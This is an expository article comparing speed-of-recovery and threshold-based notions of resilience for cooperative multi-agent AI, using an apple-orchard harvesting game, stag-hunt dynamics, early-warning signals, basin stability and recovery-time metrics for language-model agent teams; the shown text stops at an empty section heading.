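# Engineering and ecological resilience in cooperative AI: speed of recovery or persistence of function

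## Holling's two meanings of resilience and the AI systems they are applied to

Resilience is a system's capacity to cope with disturbance, which is any event that pushes it away from its usual behaviour. Ecologists use the word for two different properties, which C. S. Holling separated in 1973 and named in 1996. *Engineering resilience* is how fast a system returns to its steady state after a disturbance. *Ecological resilience* is how large a disturbance a system can absorb before it moves to a different regime, a pattern of behaviour that the system's own feedbacks keep in place. Researchers in cooperative AI, who design groups of artificial agents that achieve good results for the whole group, now measure resilience too, but it is an open question which of the two properties they should measure.

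Suppose a group of agents harvests a shared orchard of six trees and 64 apples, the size used in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025). A disturbance taken from *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) then removes each apple with probability 0.7 but leaves at least one on every tree, so about 19 remain. One evaluator counts the steps until the harvest returns to its former level. Another wants to know how much worse the shock could have been, for example whether the group would have gone on harvesting or the trees would have died one after another if it had removed 55 apples instead of 45. A single run is enough to measure recovery time, but finding the largest shock the group can survive takes many runs with shocks of increasing size, because each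 run it survives gives only a lower bound.

### The rules of the orchard

The orchard comes from Commons Harvest, a standard test bed game in this field. Janssen and colleagues described the game's growth mechanism in 2010, and Perolat and colleagues adapted it for learning agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Researchers now generally use the rules in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), the reference document for a suite of more than fifty multi-agent environments.

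An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. At every time step an empty spot grows a new apple with a probability that depends on how many apples hang within two cells of it: 0.025 for three or more, 0.005 for two, 0.001 for one, and zero for none. The average wait is therefore 40 steps where apples are plentiful, but 200 or even 1,000 steps where they are scarce. An emptied tree never regrows. (Agapiou and colleagues write of patches of apples, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues of trees; the rule is the same.)

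These rules create a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by making a choice that harms the group if all agents make it. An agent alone in the orchard has no reason to eat the last apple on a tree, except near the end of the game, but when other agents are present it does have a reason, because another agent may eat the apple first.

### From stability and resilience to two kinds of resilience

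*Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) begins by contrasting engineered devices with ecosystems. Constant performance is what matters for a device that does specific tasks under a narrow range of predictable conditions. An ecosystem constantly faces unexpected conditions, so it matters more whether the relationships within it persist. Holling defined *stability* as the ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. He defined *resilience* as the ability to absorb change and still persist.

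Holling's best example of the difference is the spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada. It is very rare for decades, then breaks out and kills most of the mature balsam fir. He counted six outbreaks since the early 1700s. Between outbreaks the fir crowds out the spruce and birch, which can grow back when the fir dies. The fluctuations therefore keep the whole community going, even though the forest is a poor system when judged by constancy. Holling called it highly unstable and, for that very reason, enormously resilient.

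In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, a chapter in a volume of the US National Academy of Engineering, Holling (1996) renamed the old "stability" engineering resilience and the old "resilience" ecological resilience. Engineering resilience "focuses on efficiency, constancy, and predictability", which engineers want from a fail-safe design. Ecological resilience "focuses on persistence, change, and unpredictability", and belongs with what he called safe-fail design. He summarized the difference as one between the efficiency of a function and its existence. Holling argued that anyone who designs with ecosystems should put ecological resilience first. He drew this view from grasslands, forests and fisheries that managers had made fragile by steadying their yields.

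Holling's 1996 definition of engineering resilience includes both resistance to disturbance and speed of return. Later writers have mostly kept only the speed. *Network Resilience* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020), a review that covers systems from ecology to power grids, defines engineering resilience by the rate or time of recovery. It gives the 2003 Italian blackout as an example, after which power came back to most places within hours. Its example of ecological resilience is the tree cover of Africa, Australia and South America, which clusters in three states: forest, savanna and treeless land.

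Both properties presuppose a function, the service by which someone judges the system. Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues (2023), in *A resilience glossary shaped by context*, make this a condition of using the word "resilience", since without a desired or acceptable state there is nothing to maintain or restore. An evaluator has to choose the function, because neither nature nor a game supplies it. In the orchard, the evaluator might choose the total harvest, the number of living trees, or an equal division of the apples, and a group could be resilient in one of these and not in another.

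### The ball and the landscape

Holling explained the distinction with a ball on a surface. The ball's position is the state of the system, and the slopes are the forces that move it. For engineering resilience, the surface is a single bowl. Wherever the ball starts, it ends at the bottom, so the only things to measure are how hard it is to push and how quickly it rolls back. For ecological resilience, the surface has more than one valley, and a push can carry the ball over a ridge. The surface also changes over time, so that smaller and smaller pushes are enough to move the ball over the ridge, until it rolls into the next valley without any push.

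The 1973 paper has an earlier version of the picture, a bowl with a slice cut out of its side. Holling gave two measures of what he then called resilience. One is the area from which the ball still rolls to the bottom. The other is the height of the lowest point of the rim, which shows how far the forces must change before every path leads out. He would measure stability by the steepness of the slopes at the bottom of the bowl. He conceded that these measurements require an immense amount of knowledge about a system.

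A single apple tree is simple enough to work through. Give it twelve spots for apples, treat every spot as a neighbour of every other, and let the agents pick one apple every ten steps, or 0.1 per step. With *x* apples on the tree, and *x* at least three, average growth per step is

0.025 × (12 − *x*).

Growth and picking balance at eight apples. This is the *steady state*, a condition that doesn't change unless something disturbs it. If a shock leaves six apples, growth exceeds picking and the gap closes by 2.5 per cent per step, so half of it is gone after about 28 steps. The first evaluator wants to measure this percentage, the *return rate*, which is the speed at which a small deviation from the steady state shrinks.

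With only two apples left, the lower growth probability applies. The tree grows 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 apples per step, half of what the agents take, and it heads for zero. The *threshold*, the edge beyond which the system goes elsewhere, therefore lies between three apples and two. The *basin of attraction* is the set of states from which the system returns to a given regime, here everything from three apples to twelve. A tree at its steady state can lose five apples and recover but cannot lose six, and five is the second evaluator's number. (In an actual game chance blurs the edge, since the agents may take the third apple before another grows.)

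A tree that falls past the threshold and dies has undergone a *regime shift*, a move from one regime to another that does not reverse when the disturbance ends. Holling's 1973 paper describes a natural example in a small crater lake in Italy. The lake stayed poor in nutrients and life while the land around it turned from steppe to grassland to forest. Then, in about 171 BC, the Romans built the Via Cassia, which slightly altered the flow of water, and the whole lake changed.

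*Hysteresis* is dependence on history, so undoing the cause of a shift is not enough to undo the shift. If the agents speed up to one apple every four steps, they pick faster than the tree can regrow apples at any size, and it declines. If they return to their old pace when two apples remain, the tree still dies. To save it at that point, they must pick less than one apple every twenty steps. With one apple left, they must pick less than one every ninety steps or so. Once the last apple is gone, the tree cannot recover even if they stop picking.

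*Robustness*, which is easy to confuse with both kinds of resilience, is how much performance a system keeps while a disturbance is acting on it. A group that brings in nine-tenths of its usual harvest while two greedy newcomers roam the orchard is robust, whatever happens after they leave. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that recovered well from badly disturbed starting positions but failed under constant noise in their observations, and others that coped with the noise but recovered poorly.

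Holling wrote that the choice between his two definitions depends on whether one assumes that several stable states exist. If a system has only one, or if engineers can build it to have only one, then measures such as return time are the only possible ones, because the system has no other stable state to shift into. "But nature is different", he added. In *Ecological resilience*, Allen, Garmestiani and colleagues (2016) make the same distinction and reject the assumption of a single equilibrium for systems of people and nature. For AI agents, whether several stable states exist is a factual question about each system, and it is difficult to answer because the vocabulary is loose. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) points out that terms such as basin and threshold are exact in mathematics but often serve as metaphors outside it.

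The apple tree's threshold comes from the rules of the game, so the orchard certainly has two regimes. The calculation assumes that agents pick at a constant rate, but real agents react. If they pick less when apples are scarce, the tree survives larger shocks. Whether the agents' behaviour has regimes of its own is a separate question, and the answer may depend on how the agents work.

### Trained policies and language-model agents

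In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn from rewards while acting in a shared environment. Each learns a policy, a rule that turns its observations into actions. In their 2024 experiments, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues gave every agent its own neural network and trained it over 769 rounds of the game, without the shocks that came later. Agapiou and colleagues trained each of their agents for a billion steps, then tested them with unfamiliar agents and no retraining. The policy is usually fixed by the time of such a test. An agent may act differently after a shock because it sees fewer apples, but it still follows the same policy. "Recovery" then means that the apples and the harvest come back. The policies themselves can drift away and return only if training continues.

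Holling's picture fits the training process most directly. Wolfram Barfuss, in *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* (2023), explains that a collective of reinforcement learners can be modelled as a dynamical system, in which basins and thresholds have exact definitions. Such models are idealised because their agents learn as if they had a perfect model of their current environment, including the other agents.

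A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions over many steps. The model's weights normally stay fixed, but its behaviour also depends on text that changes during the game. The agents in the 2025 study by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues ran on GPT-4 and received a written description of their surroundings. In half of the conditions, they could send one another messages of up to 50 words. After each scenario, they answered twenty questions about their play and stored the lessons in a lasting memory. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, tested much newer models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in a variant of Commons Harvest with hidden rules for growth and reward. Those agents could not talk to one another, but each kept notes and carried its lessons from one trial to the next. The state of such a group thus includes prompts,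 messages and notes as well as apples, and the notes could still reflect a shock long after the apples have grown back.

Few papers apply Holling's distinction directly to AI systems. A 2017 article by Donges and Barfuss comes close, examining social-ecological resilience "from a multi-agent-environment perspective". *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018) cites it. In 2024, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues set out to define resilience for cooperative AI and found no clear definition in the field. After surveying several disciplines, including ecology, they defined it as a group's ability to "anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from, and transform" when events threaten its joint welfare. This definition covers both of Holling's properties without giving priority to either.

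Other researchers choose between the two meanings implicitly, through what they measure. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), on software that relieves congestion in power grids, reports how long performance degrades and how long restoration takes, both of which are measures of speed. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, combine absorption of a shock and recovery from it in one number. The main score in Melting Pot is the average reward that the tested agents earn while unfamiliar agents are present, which is closer to robustness than to either kind of resilience. But a measure is only weak evidence of what its users believe resilience is. Recovery time is easy to measure from a single run, and some researchers may report it for that reason alone.

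## How a system can recover quickly and still collapse easily

The apple tree has both a return rate and a threshold, but an evaluator generally cannot infer one from the other. One group can recover from small disturbances faster than another and still collapse under a shock that the other survives. A model with one variable and two constants is enough to show why.

### Two numbers from one stag hunt

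In the *stag hunt*, a standard game in the theory of cooperation, each agent chooses between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if its partner does the same, and hunting a hare alone, which always succeeds. Let *x* be the share of agents in a large group who cooperate by hunting the stag. If partners meet at random, a cooperator earns *r* × *x* on average, while an agent who hunts a hare always earns *r* × *a*. The constant *r* sets the size of all payoffs, and *a*, between 0 and 1, is the value of a hare as a fraction of a stag.

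Agents gradually switch to whatever pays better. The usual equation for this is *replicator dynamics*, in which the share of a choice grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the group's average. The average here is *x* × *rx* + (1 − *x*) × *ra*. Cooperators exceed it by (1 − *x*)(*rx* − *ra*), so

d*x*/d*t* = *r* *x*(1 − *x*)(*x* − *a*).

When *x* is above *a*, cooperation pays better and spreads until everyone cooperates. When *x* is below *a*, it dies out. Full cooperation and no cooperation are therefore both stable, and the threshold between their basins lies at *a*. A group that starts with everyone cooperating can lose any share of its cooperators smaller than 1 − *a* and still recover. (To "lose" a cooperator means that the agent starts going alone, not that it leaves the group.)

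For the return rate, write *y* = 1 − *x* for the share of agents who have stopped cooperating. The equation becomes

d*y*/d*t* = −*r* *y*(1 − *y*)(1 − *a* − *y*).

If *y* is small, the two brackets are close to 1 and 1 − *a*, so d*y*/d*t* ≈ −*r*(1 − *a*)*y*. A small gap therefore closes at the rate *r*(1 − *a*).

The return rate contains *r* and the tolerated loss doesn't. Anyone who makes the agents revise their choices twice as often doubles *r*, and with it the return rate, but the threshold stays where it was. Two systems with different values of *r* and *a* can therefore rank one way on speed and the other way on tolerance:

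| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of payoffs, *r* | 10 | 1 |
| Threshold, *a* | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Return rate, *r*(1 − *a*) | 2 | 0.7 |
| Tolerated loss of cooperators, 1 − *a* | 20% | 70% |
| Time to regain 99% cooperation after a 10% loss | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| The same after a 19% loss | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| The same after a 30% loss | never | 6.3 |

An evaluator who compared recovery times would prefer A, even after a 19 per cent loss that came within one percentage point of making it collapse. A loss of 30 per cent leaves 70 per cent of the agents cooperating, which is below A's threshold but far above B's. Cooperation in A then falls to 1 per cent of the group within about 1.2 units of time, because a large *r* speeds up collapse as well as recovery.

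*Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* works through a stag hunt with the equation d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(5*x* − 3), which is the same model with *r* = 5 and *a* = 0.6. Its return rate is 2, the same as system A's, but it tolerates a loss of 40 per cent, twice as much as A. Other games in the same text have only one stable state. In the prisoner's dilemma this is universal defection, so there is no basin of cooperation to measure. In the hawk-dove game it is a fixed mixture of aggressive and peaceful players. Any mixture of the two returns to it, so only the speed of return can be measured.

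The threshold also depends on how agents learn from one another. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) studies a stag hunt in which each agent's partners always include the agent it compares itself with. This enlarges the basin of defection. With *k* partners, cooperation is no longer stable if *k*(1 − *a*) is 1 or less. By that formula, cooperation would need at least six partners to be stable at A's value of *a*, but only two at B's.

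Kovalenko and Sornette (2012), in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, describe the return rate as a local property and the size of the basin as a non-local one. The return rate depends only on the forces right beside the steady state, whereas the size of the basin depends on forces too far away for small deviations to reach. In a system with many variables, the direction in which small deviations shrink most slowly sets the return rate.

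### Why the two measures often fall together

If hares slowly became more valuable, *a* would rise while *r* stayed at 10. As *a* rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the return rate would fall from 2 to 0.5, and the loss the group can tolerate would fall from 20 to 5 per cent. Both reach zero at *a* = 1, where full cooperation stops being stable. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* calls such a critical value a *tipping point*, as distinct from a threshold.

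This decline of the return rate near a tipping point is called *critical slowing down*. An observer can detect it without delivering large shocks, because small random disturbances hit most systems all the time. If deviations shrink at a rate λ, a fraction e^(−λ) of each is left after one unit of time, so successive measurements resemble each other more closely as λ falls. The usual measure of this resemblance is the *lag-1 autocorrelation*, the correlation between each measurement and the next. In the simplest linear model, it rises from 0.14 at λ = 2 to 0.61 at λ = 0.5. The variance of the deviations quadruples over the same range, because each one fades more slowly and new ones add to it. Rising autocorrelation and rising variance are the two best-known *early-warning signals* of a regime shift.

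Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, tested the theory on budding yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside the cell, so each benefits from sugar released by its neighbours. Growth per cell was about 40 per cent higher at intermediate densities than at low ones. Every day the researchers moved a small part of each culture into fresh medium, for example 1 part in 750 (a dilution factor of 750). This dilution acts like a death rate. At a dilution factor of 250, all populations survived. Between 500 and 1,600, those that started below a critical density died out, while the others settled at a stable density. At higher dilution factors, all populations collapsed.

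As dilution increased, the stable density and the critical density moved towards each other, so the basin shrank. A day of salt shock confirmed this, since populations at low dilution factors recovered and those at higher ones went extinct. The team then followed at least 46 replicate populations for five days to look for warning signals. The standard deviation of density relative to its mean began to climb at a dilution factor of about 1,000 and more than quadrupled as populations approached the tipping point. The typical time over which fluctuations stayed correlated grew from less than two days to more than a week. Skewness, another proposed signal, didn't change systematically. This is strong evidence because the team had located the threshold by direct experiment, so they knew how close each population was to collapse without relying on the signals.

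Cooperation among simulated agents can behave in the same way. In *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2016) introduced a single cheater into a network of cooperators under gradually changing conditions. The community took longer on average to get rid of cheaters as the risk of collapse increased.

*Human Values Matter* (2026) applies the idea to communities of language-model agents whose values the experimenters vary. It reports a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.985 in one condition and 0.958 in another. By the linear formula, deviations fade almost three times as slowly at 0.985 as at 0.958. The paper takes the higher figure as a sign that the community is closer to a tipping point. That follows only if the community has a tipping point and its return rate and basin shrink together.

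### Collapse without slowing down

The speed at which a population recovers and the size of the loss it can survive don't always shrink together, even in yeast. In *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015) drove yeast populations to collapse over a few weeks, either by raising the dilution factor by 10 per cent a day or by cutting the sucrose by 20 per cent a day. They measured the return rate and the number of cells a population could lose without dying out. For the same decline in the tolerated loss, the return rate fell less when sucrose was cut, so it gave a weaker warning of collapse. Variation rose clearly before both kinds of collapse, but the upward trend in autocorrelation time was not statistically significant in either.

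They then simulated a fall in dilution, which helps the yeast, together with a fall in the environment's capacity to support yeast, which harms it. The basin shrank while the return rate rose. The same can happen in the stag hunt. A group that moved from B's settings to A's would have nearly three times its original return rate and less than a third of its original tolerance. Anyone who watched only the group's autocorrelation would conclude that it had become safer.

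The apple tree from the orchard also gives no such warning. With three or more apples on the tree, each additional apple reduces growth by 0.025 per step, so the return rate is 2.5 per cent however fast the agents pick. If the agents double their picking from 0.1 to 0.2 apples per step, the steady state drops from eight apples to four and the tolerated loss from five apples to one, but a small gap closes as fast as before.

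An evaluator could at least notice that the tree held fewer apples. *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) describes a model of the Amazon that lacks even that clue. In the model, forest grows only where tree cover exceeds a critical level, because trees recycle the rain they need. Drier conditions raise the critical level but don't change the steady-state cover or the return rate, which depend only on how fast trees grow and die. The forest therefore looks the same and recovers from small losses at the same speed until the critical level reaches the steady state and the forest regime disappears.

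Warning signals can also be missed in other ways when a system has several variables. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found fairly simple ecological models in which the most common signals do not appear before a collapse. Whether they appear depends on the directions in which the system's variables move together, and researchers often learn those directions only after the collapse.

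A sudden large shock can push a system into another state without any preceding decline. According to *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial meltdowns, such a shift should give no early warning. System A is an example, because nothing about it has to change before the day it loses 30 per cent of its cooperators.

Chance can also flip a system, as a single large shock can. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, argue that noise can do this even when conditions haven't changed, and that no signal foretells it. They simulated 20,000 runs each of two models and picked out the few hundred in which chance had produced a very large deviation. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise beforehand in both models, even though one had only a single stable state and so had no other regime to fall into. The rise was therefore a feature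 of large random deviations in general.

The warning would come too late anyway. The average wait for a deviation of size *L* grows as exp(*L*²/σ²), where σ is the strength of the noise, but the excursion takes a time that grows only as log(*L*/σ). The wait therefore depends strongly on the distance to the threshold. If the return rate is the same, a system whose threshold is 2σ away will flip about 150 times as often as one whose threshold is 3σ away.

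The objection limits the use of early-warning signals but does not invalidate the yeast result. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings warned that researchers who search the historical record for collapses and then look for signals before them will find false signals. They added that experiments with replicates avoid this mistake entirely, and Dai and colleagues used replicates.

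TipPFN, a machine-learning model introduced in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026), detected approaching transitions earlier and more accurately than the classical signals in 13 of 14 test systems. A better detector may pick up deterioration that autocorrelation misses, but it can't predict an external shock if the system's past behaviour shows no sign of it.

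### Basin stability

If the return rate is an unreliable guide to the size of the basin, an evaluator can estimate that size directly. Menck and colleagues proposed *basin stability*, the share of sampled disturbances from which a system returns to the desired regime. The evaluator chooses a region *Q* of possible states, starts the system from many random points in it, and records the fraction of runs that end in the desired regime. This fraction estimates how much of *Q* lies inside the basin, with an error that depends on the number of runs.

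They meant this to improve on measuring the basin's width in one direction. A stag hunt with a single variable has only one direction, but a group of a hundred agents can be disturbed in many, and nobody knows in advance which matters most. For small games, basin sizes can be calculated exactly. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) computes the size of both basins for a stag hunt between two players who each adjust their own probability of cooperating.

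Menck and colleagues also used basin stability to help explain why real power grids and neural networks are much more regular than random networks. They simulated 100 coupled oscillators that must stay in step, as the machines in a power grid must. As the connections became more random, a standard measure based on small deviations improved, which suggests that random networks are best, but basin stability fell sharply. Menck and colleagues conjecture that real networks are more regular partly because they need to survive large disturbances.

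Basin stability depends on *Q*. In the stag hunt, if every loss from 0 to 100 per cent of cooperators is equally likely, basin stability is 0.2 for system A and 0.7 for system B. If losses range only up to 40 per cent, the figures are 0.5 and 1. If they never exceed 20 per cent, both systems score 1. Menck and colleagues tried other regions for their oscillators and saw no qualitative difference, but this may not hold for other systems. *The impact of model detail on power grid resilience measures* (2015) disturbs only one node of the grid at a time, so its scores exclude simultaneous failures at several nodes.

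Because disturbances may not be equally likely either, Menck and colleagues suggest combining the measure with a more realistic distribution. For example, the orchard shock removes each apple with probability 0.7. A tree with eight apples keeps at least three, and so survives at the old picking rate, about 45 per cent of the time. If each apple disappears with probability 0.5 instead, the same tree survives about 86 per cent of the time. If picking doubles and the tree starts with only four apples, it survives the original shock about 8 per cent of the time, although its return rate is still 2.5 per cent.

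An average over random disturbances can also hide a weak spot. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) instead measures the weakest disturbance that can push a system into an undesired regime, which corresponds to the thinnest part of the basin. In the stag hunt, this threshold is again 1 − *a*. The two measures can disagree widely in a network of agents, because a group might survive almost every random loss of ten members and still collapse if it lost two particular ones. Random sampling would rarely select that pair, but an attacker might look for it.

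## The case for judging by speed of recovery

The operators of a running service can't push it to collapse in order to find its threshold, but they can time every outage.

The general case for judging by recovery time is older than language models. Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002), made it for large internet services. He regarded hardware faults, software bugs and operators' mistakes as facts to cope with, not as problems that someone would eventually solve. The share of time for which a system works, its *availability*, is

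MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR),

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to recovery. Only the ratio of the two matters, so halving the recovery time does as much good as doubling the time between failures. Well-managed servers then worked 99 to 99.9 per cent of the time, which left 8 to 80 hours of downtime a year. An hour of it cost a shop like Amazon about $200,000 and a stockbroker about $6 million.

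Fox also thought recovery times were easier to verify than failure times. Disk makers quoted a mean time to failure of 120 years, which nobody could check without many machines or a long wait. Even the slowest commercial databases, by contrast, recovered within days. Short outages also do less damage than long ones. eBay was down for 280 minutes in April 2002. One six-minute outage a week would have added up to about as much downtime over a year, but each would have affected far fewer users.

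The argument requires that someone has specified what a working system does and that operators can return it to that state. Fox's group was building an undo function for a mail server so that operators could reverse their own mistakes. It had also cut the recovery time of a satellite ground station by a factor of three to four by restarting only parts of the software. Many cooperative AI systems also meet both conditions. A team of agents that books flights has a definite task, and its operators can restart it, clear its notes or restore saved weights. Because they can restore the system themselves, the size of the disturbance it can absorb before leaving its working state, which is Holling's concern, matters less to them than how long recovery takes.

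Recovery time can also settle practical choices, such as when to call a language-model agent to repair an online service. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) compares an agent that diagnoses the fault with the automatic restart built into Kubernetes, a common program for running such services. Services that receive users' requests directly recovered in 73.4 seconds with the agent and 75.1 without it. Other services took about 23 seconds with the agent, 2.3 times as long as with the automatic restart, because the model alone took 13 seconds. When several services failed together, parallel repair was up to five times as fast.

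### Systems that return from every state

Holling accepted return time as the measure for systems with a single stable state. *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control* (Dijkstra, 1974) showed computer scientists how to build such systems from machines that can each see only their neighbours. The designer declares some of the group's states *legitimate*. The group is *self-stabilizing* if it always reaches a legitimate state in a finite number of moves, whatever state it starts in and whichever machine moves next, and then stays among the legitimate states. None of the earlier designs Dijkstra knew had this property. If an error put them in an illegitimate state, they could stay there forever, "and usually did!", so they had what an ecologist would call a second regime.

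Dijkstra's first solution makes machines in a ring take turns, for example at writing to a shared file. Each machine holds a number from 0 to *K* − 1, where *K* is at least the number of machines. One special machine has the turn when its number equals its left-hand neighbour's, and it ends the turn by adding 1 to its number, going back to 0 after *K* − 1. Any other machine has the turn when its number differs from its left-hand neighbour's, and it ends the turn by copying that neighbour's number. A state is legitimate if exactly one machine has the turn.

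In a ring of three machines with *K* = 3, the special machine's number is listed first. From 0, 0, 0 the ring moves to 1, 0, 0, then 1, 1, 0, then 1, 1, 1, when the turn returns to the special machine. If a fault sets the numbers to 0, 1, 0, all three machines have the turn at once. If the first machine then moves, the numbers become 1, 1, 0. If the second moves, they become 0, 0, 0, and if the third moves, they become 0, 1, 1. Exactly one machine has the turn in each of these states, so a single move repairs the fault.

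Longer rings may need more moves, but they always recover. Ordinary machines only copy, so new numbers can come only from the special machine. At the start, at least one of the *K* numbers is missing from the ordinary machines. When the special machine reaches a missing number, it cannot move again until that number has been copied all the way round the ring, when every machine holds it.

*Introducing the Self-Stabilizing SLEEPING Model* (2026) gives the current definition of self-stabilization, which has two parts. *Convergence* means that every run from any state reaches a legitimate one, and *correctness* means that every run from a legitimate state meets the specification. Researchers compare self-stabilizing algorithms by *stabilization time*, counted in rounds. A round is roughly the time it takes until every machine that was due to move has either moved or no longer needs to. Basin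 stability could not distinguish these algorithms, because each would score 1 for any region of states.

The guarantee covers faults that scramble the numbers but not faults that change the rules. For machines that keep breaking the rules, researchers instead count how many faulty members a system can tolerate. Dijkstra could also reason about every possible move because each rule fits on one line. A trained policy or a language model has no short rules like these, so designers of AI teams can more easily give this guarantee for the software around the agents, such as a turn-taking protocol, than for the agents' own behaviour.

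### Timing the recovery of language-model agents

*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts mean time to recovery to teams of language-model agents. It covers faults in which the agents keep running but their reasoning drifts from the task, their memories disagree or their coordination breaks down.

Recovery time runs from when a monitor detects a fault to when the team works coherently again. The evaluator averages recovery times over each agent's faults, then over the agents. Because a few recoveries wait for a human and take much longer than the rest, Or also suggests reporting the median.

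He divides each recovery into detecting the fault, deciding on a remedy, and executing it. Remedies include retrying a tool, making a new plan, and returning to a saved checkpoint. The division helps operators see where they could save time, but it conflicts with the definition if the clock starts at detection, because the total then leaves out the time before anyone noticed the fault. An evaluator who injects the faults can avoid this by starting the clock at the injection.

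Or then relates recovery time to MTBF, the *mean time between faults*, which he defines as the average stretch of normal work from one recovery to the next fault. His *normalized recovery ratio* is

1 − MTTR / MTBF.

Uptime is at least 1 − *x*, where *x* is MTTR/MTBF. In the long run the team works for MTBF out of every MTBF + MTTR, so its uptime is 1/(1 + *x*). The product (1 − *x*)(1 + *x*) = 1 − *x*² is never more than 1, so 1 − *x* is never more than 1/(1 + *x*). The bound is tight when recoveries are short compared with the work between them. At *x* = 0.1, the bound is 0.90 and the uptime is 0.91. At *x* = 1, the bound is zero, although the team works half the time.

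Or tested the measure in 200 runs of a workflow built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting language-model agents. The program searched a collection of news articles and flagged a fault if the best match had a similarity score below 0.6, or sometimes at random. It then chose one of four remedies by weighted random selection.

| Remedy | Runs | Median recovery time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the tool | 42 | 4.46 |
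| Make a new plan | 93 | 5.94 |
| Return to a checkpoint | 44 | 6.99 |
| Ask a human to approve | 21 | 12.22 |

The overall median recovery time was 6.21 seconds, and nine in ten recoveries took less than 10.73 seconds. But Or simulated both the faults and the time needed to decide on each remedy and carry it out, so the 12 seconds for human approval are an assumption. The benchmark shows that software can compute the measure from a log, but not how fast real teams recover.

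The mean time between faults was 6.73 seconds, which gives a ratio of 0.077, and from this Or concludes that the workflow spent about 8 per cent of its time on corrective action. By his formula, its uptime was 6.73/(6.73 + 6.21), or 52 per cent, so it spent 48 per cent of its time recovering. One step of his procedure takes the time between faults from "inter-fault intervals". If these run from one fault to the next, they already include the recovery, and the workflow would have spent 92 per cent of its time recovering.

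Experiments on running teams give a better idea of the delays that faults cause. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that a one-second delay in a single call to the language model lengthened the whole run by an average of 1.05 seconds in a minimal team of a planner and a coder. In an existing team whose agents exchange many messages, the same delay lengthened the run by an average of 48 seconds, with a median of 14. A few runs with very long delays must have pulled the average up.

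### Reward after a disturbance

Trained policies usually have no monitor that detects when coherence is restored, so researchers judge their recovery by reward. The largest study of this kind is *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Simin Li and colleagues. They use a disturbance to push a team into an unusual state, then start a new episode from that state without further disturbance. They measure resilience as the total reward the team earns in that episode, with later rewards discounted, averaged over disturbances.

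Li and colleagues ran 82,620 experiments. They trained agents with 34 different algorithm settings on 18 tasks, using five random seeds for each combination. The tasks involved robotic hands, swarms of drones, traffic signals and voltage control in power grids. They tested every trained team once under normal conditions, 13 times for robustness and 13 times for resilience, so 39,780 of the experiments tested resilience. The 13 disturbances affected what agents observed, what they did, or the environment itself. Disturbances to observations or actions were either small and applied to all agents or larger and applied to a single agent.

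Teams that earned more under normal conditions generally also recovered better from mild disturbances. This link weakened as the disturbances did more damage (the correlation for this trend was 0.76). An evaluator therefore can't use a team's ordinary performance to infer how well it will recover from severe shocks.

Teams that recovered well after interference with their actions did not reliably do so after interference with their observations, and success after a disturbance to all agents poorly predicted success after a disturbance to one. MADDPG, which adds random noise to actions throughout training, coped better with disturbed actions, whereas MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. A recovery score therefore means little unless the evaluator names the disturbance.

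Li and colleagues also found that *parameter sharing*, a common design choice in which all agents use the same network, lowered ordinary performance, robustness and resilience overall. They suggest that nodes in a power or road network need different strategies, and that a shared policy is more vulnerable when a disturbance affects the other agents. In a further analysis, however, sharing helped teams of identical agents. Choosing the best settings for each task raised resilience by 60 per cent on average, so designers can at least partly fix poor recovery.

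These results support measuring recovery separately, but Li and colleagues' score measures neither recovery time nor a threshold. Suppose a healthy team earns a reward of 1 per step and the test lasts 100 steps. One team earns nothing for 20 steps and then recovers fully. Another earns 0.8 at every step and never recovers. Without discounting, both score 80. If each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, the team that never recovers scores higher, 51 against 45. To measure speed, an evaluator has to record the reward at each step and note when it returns to normal.

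### Runs that never recover

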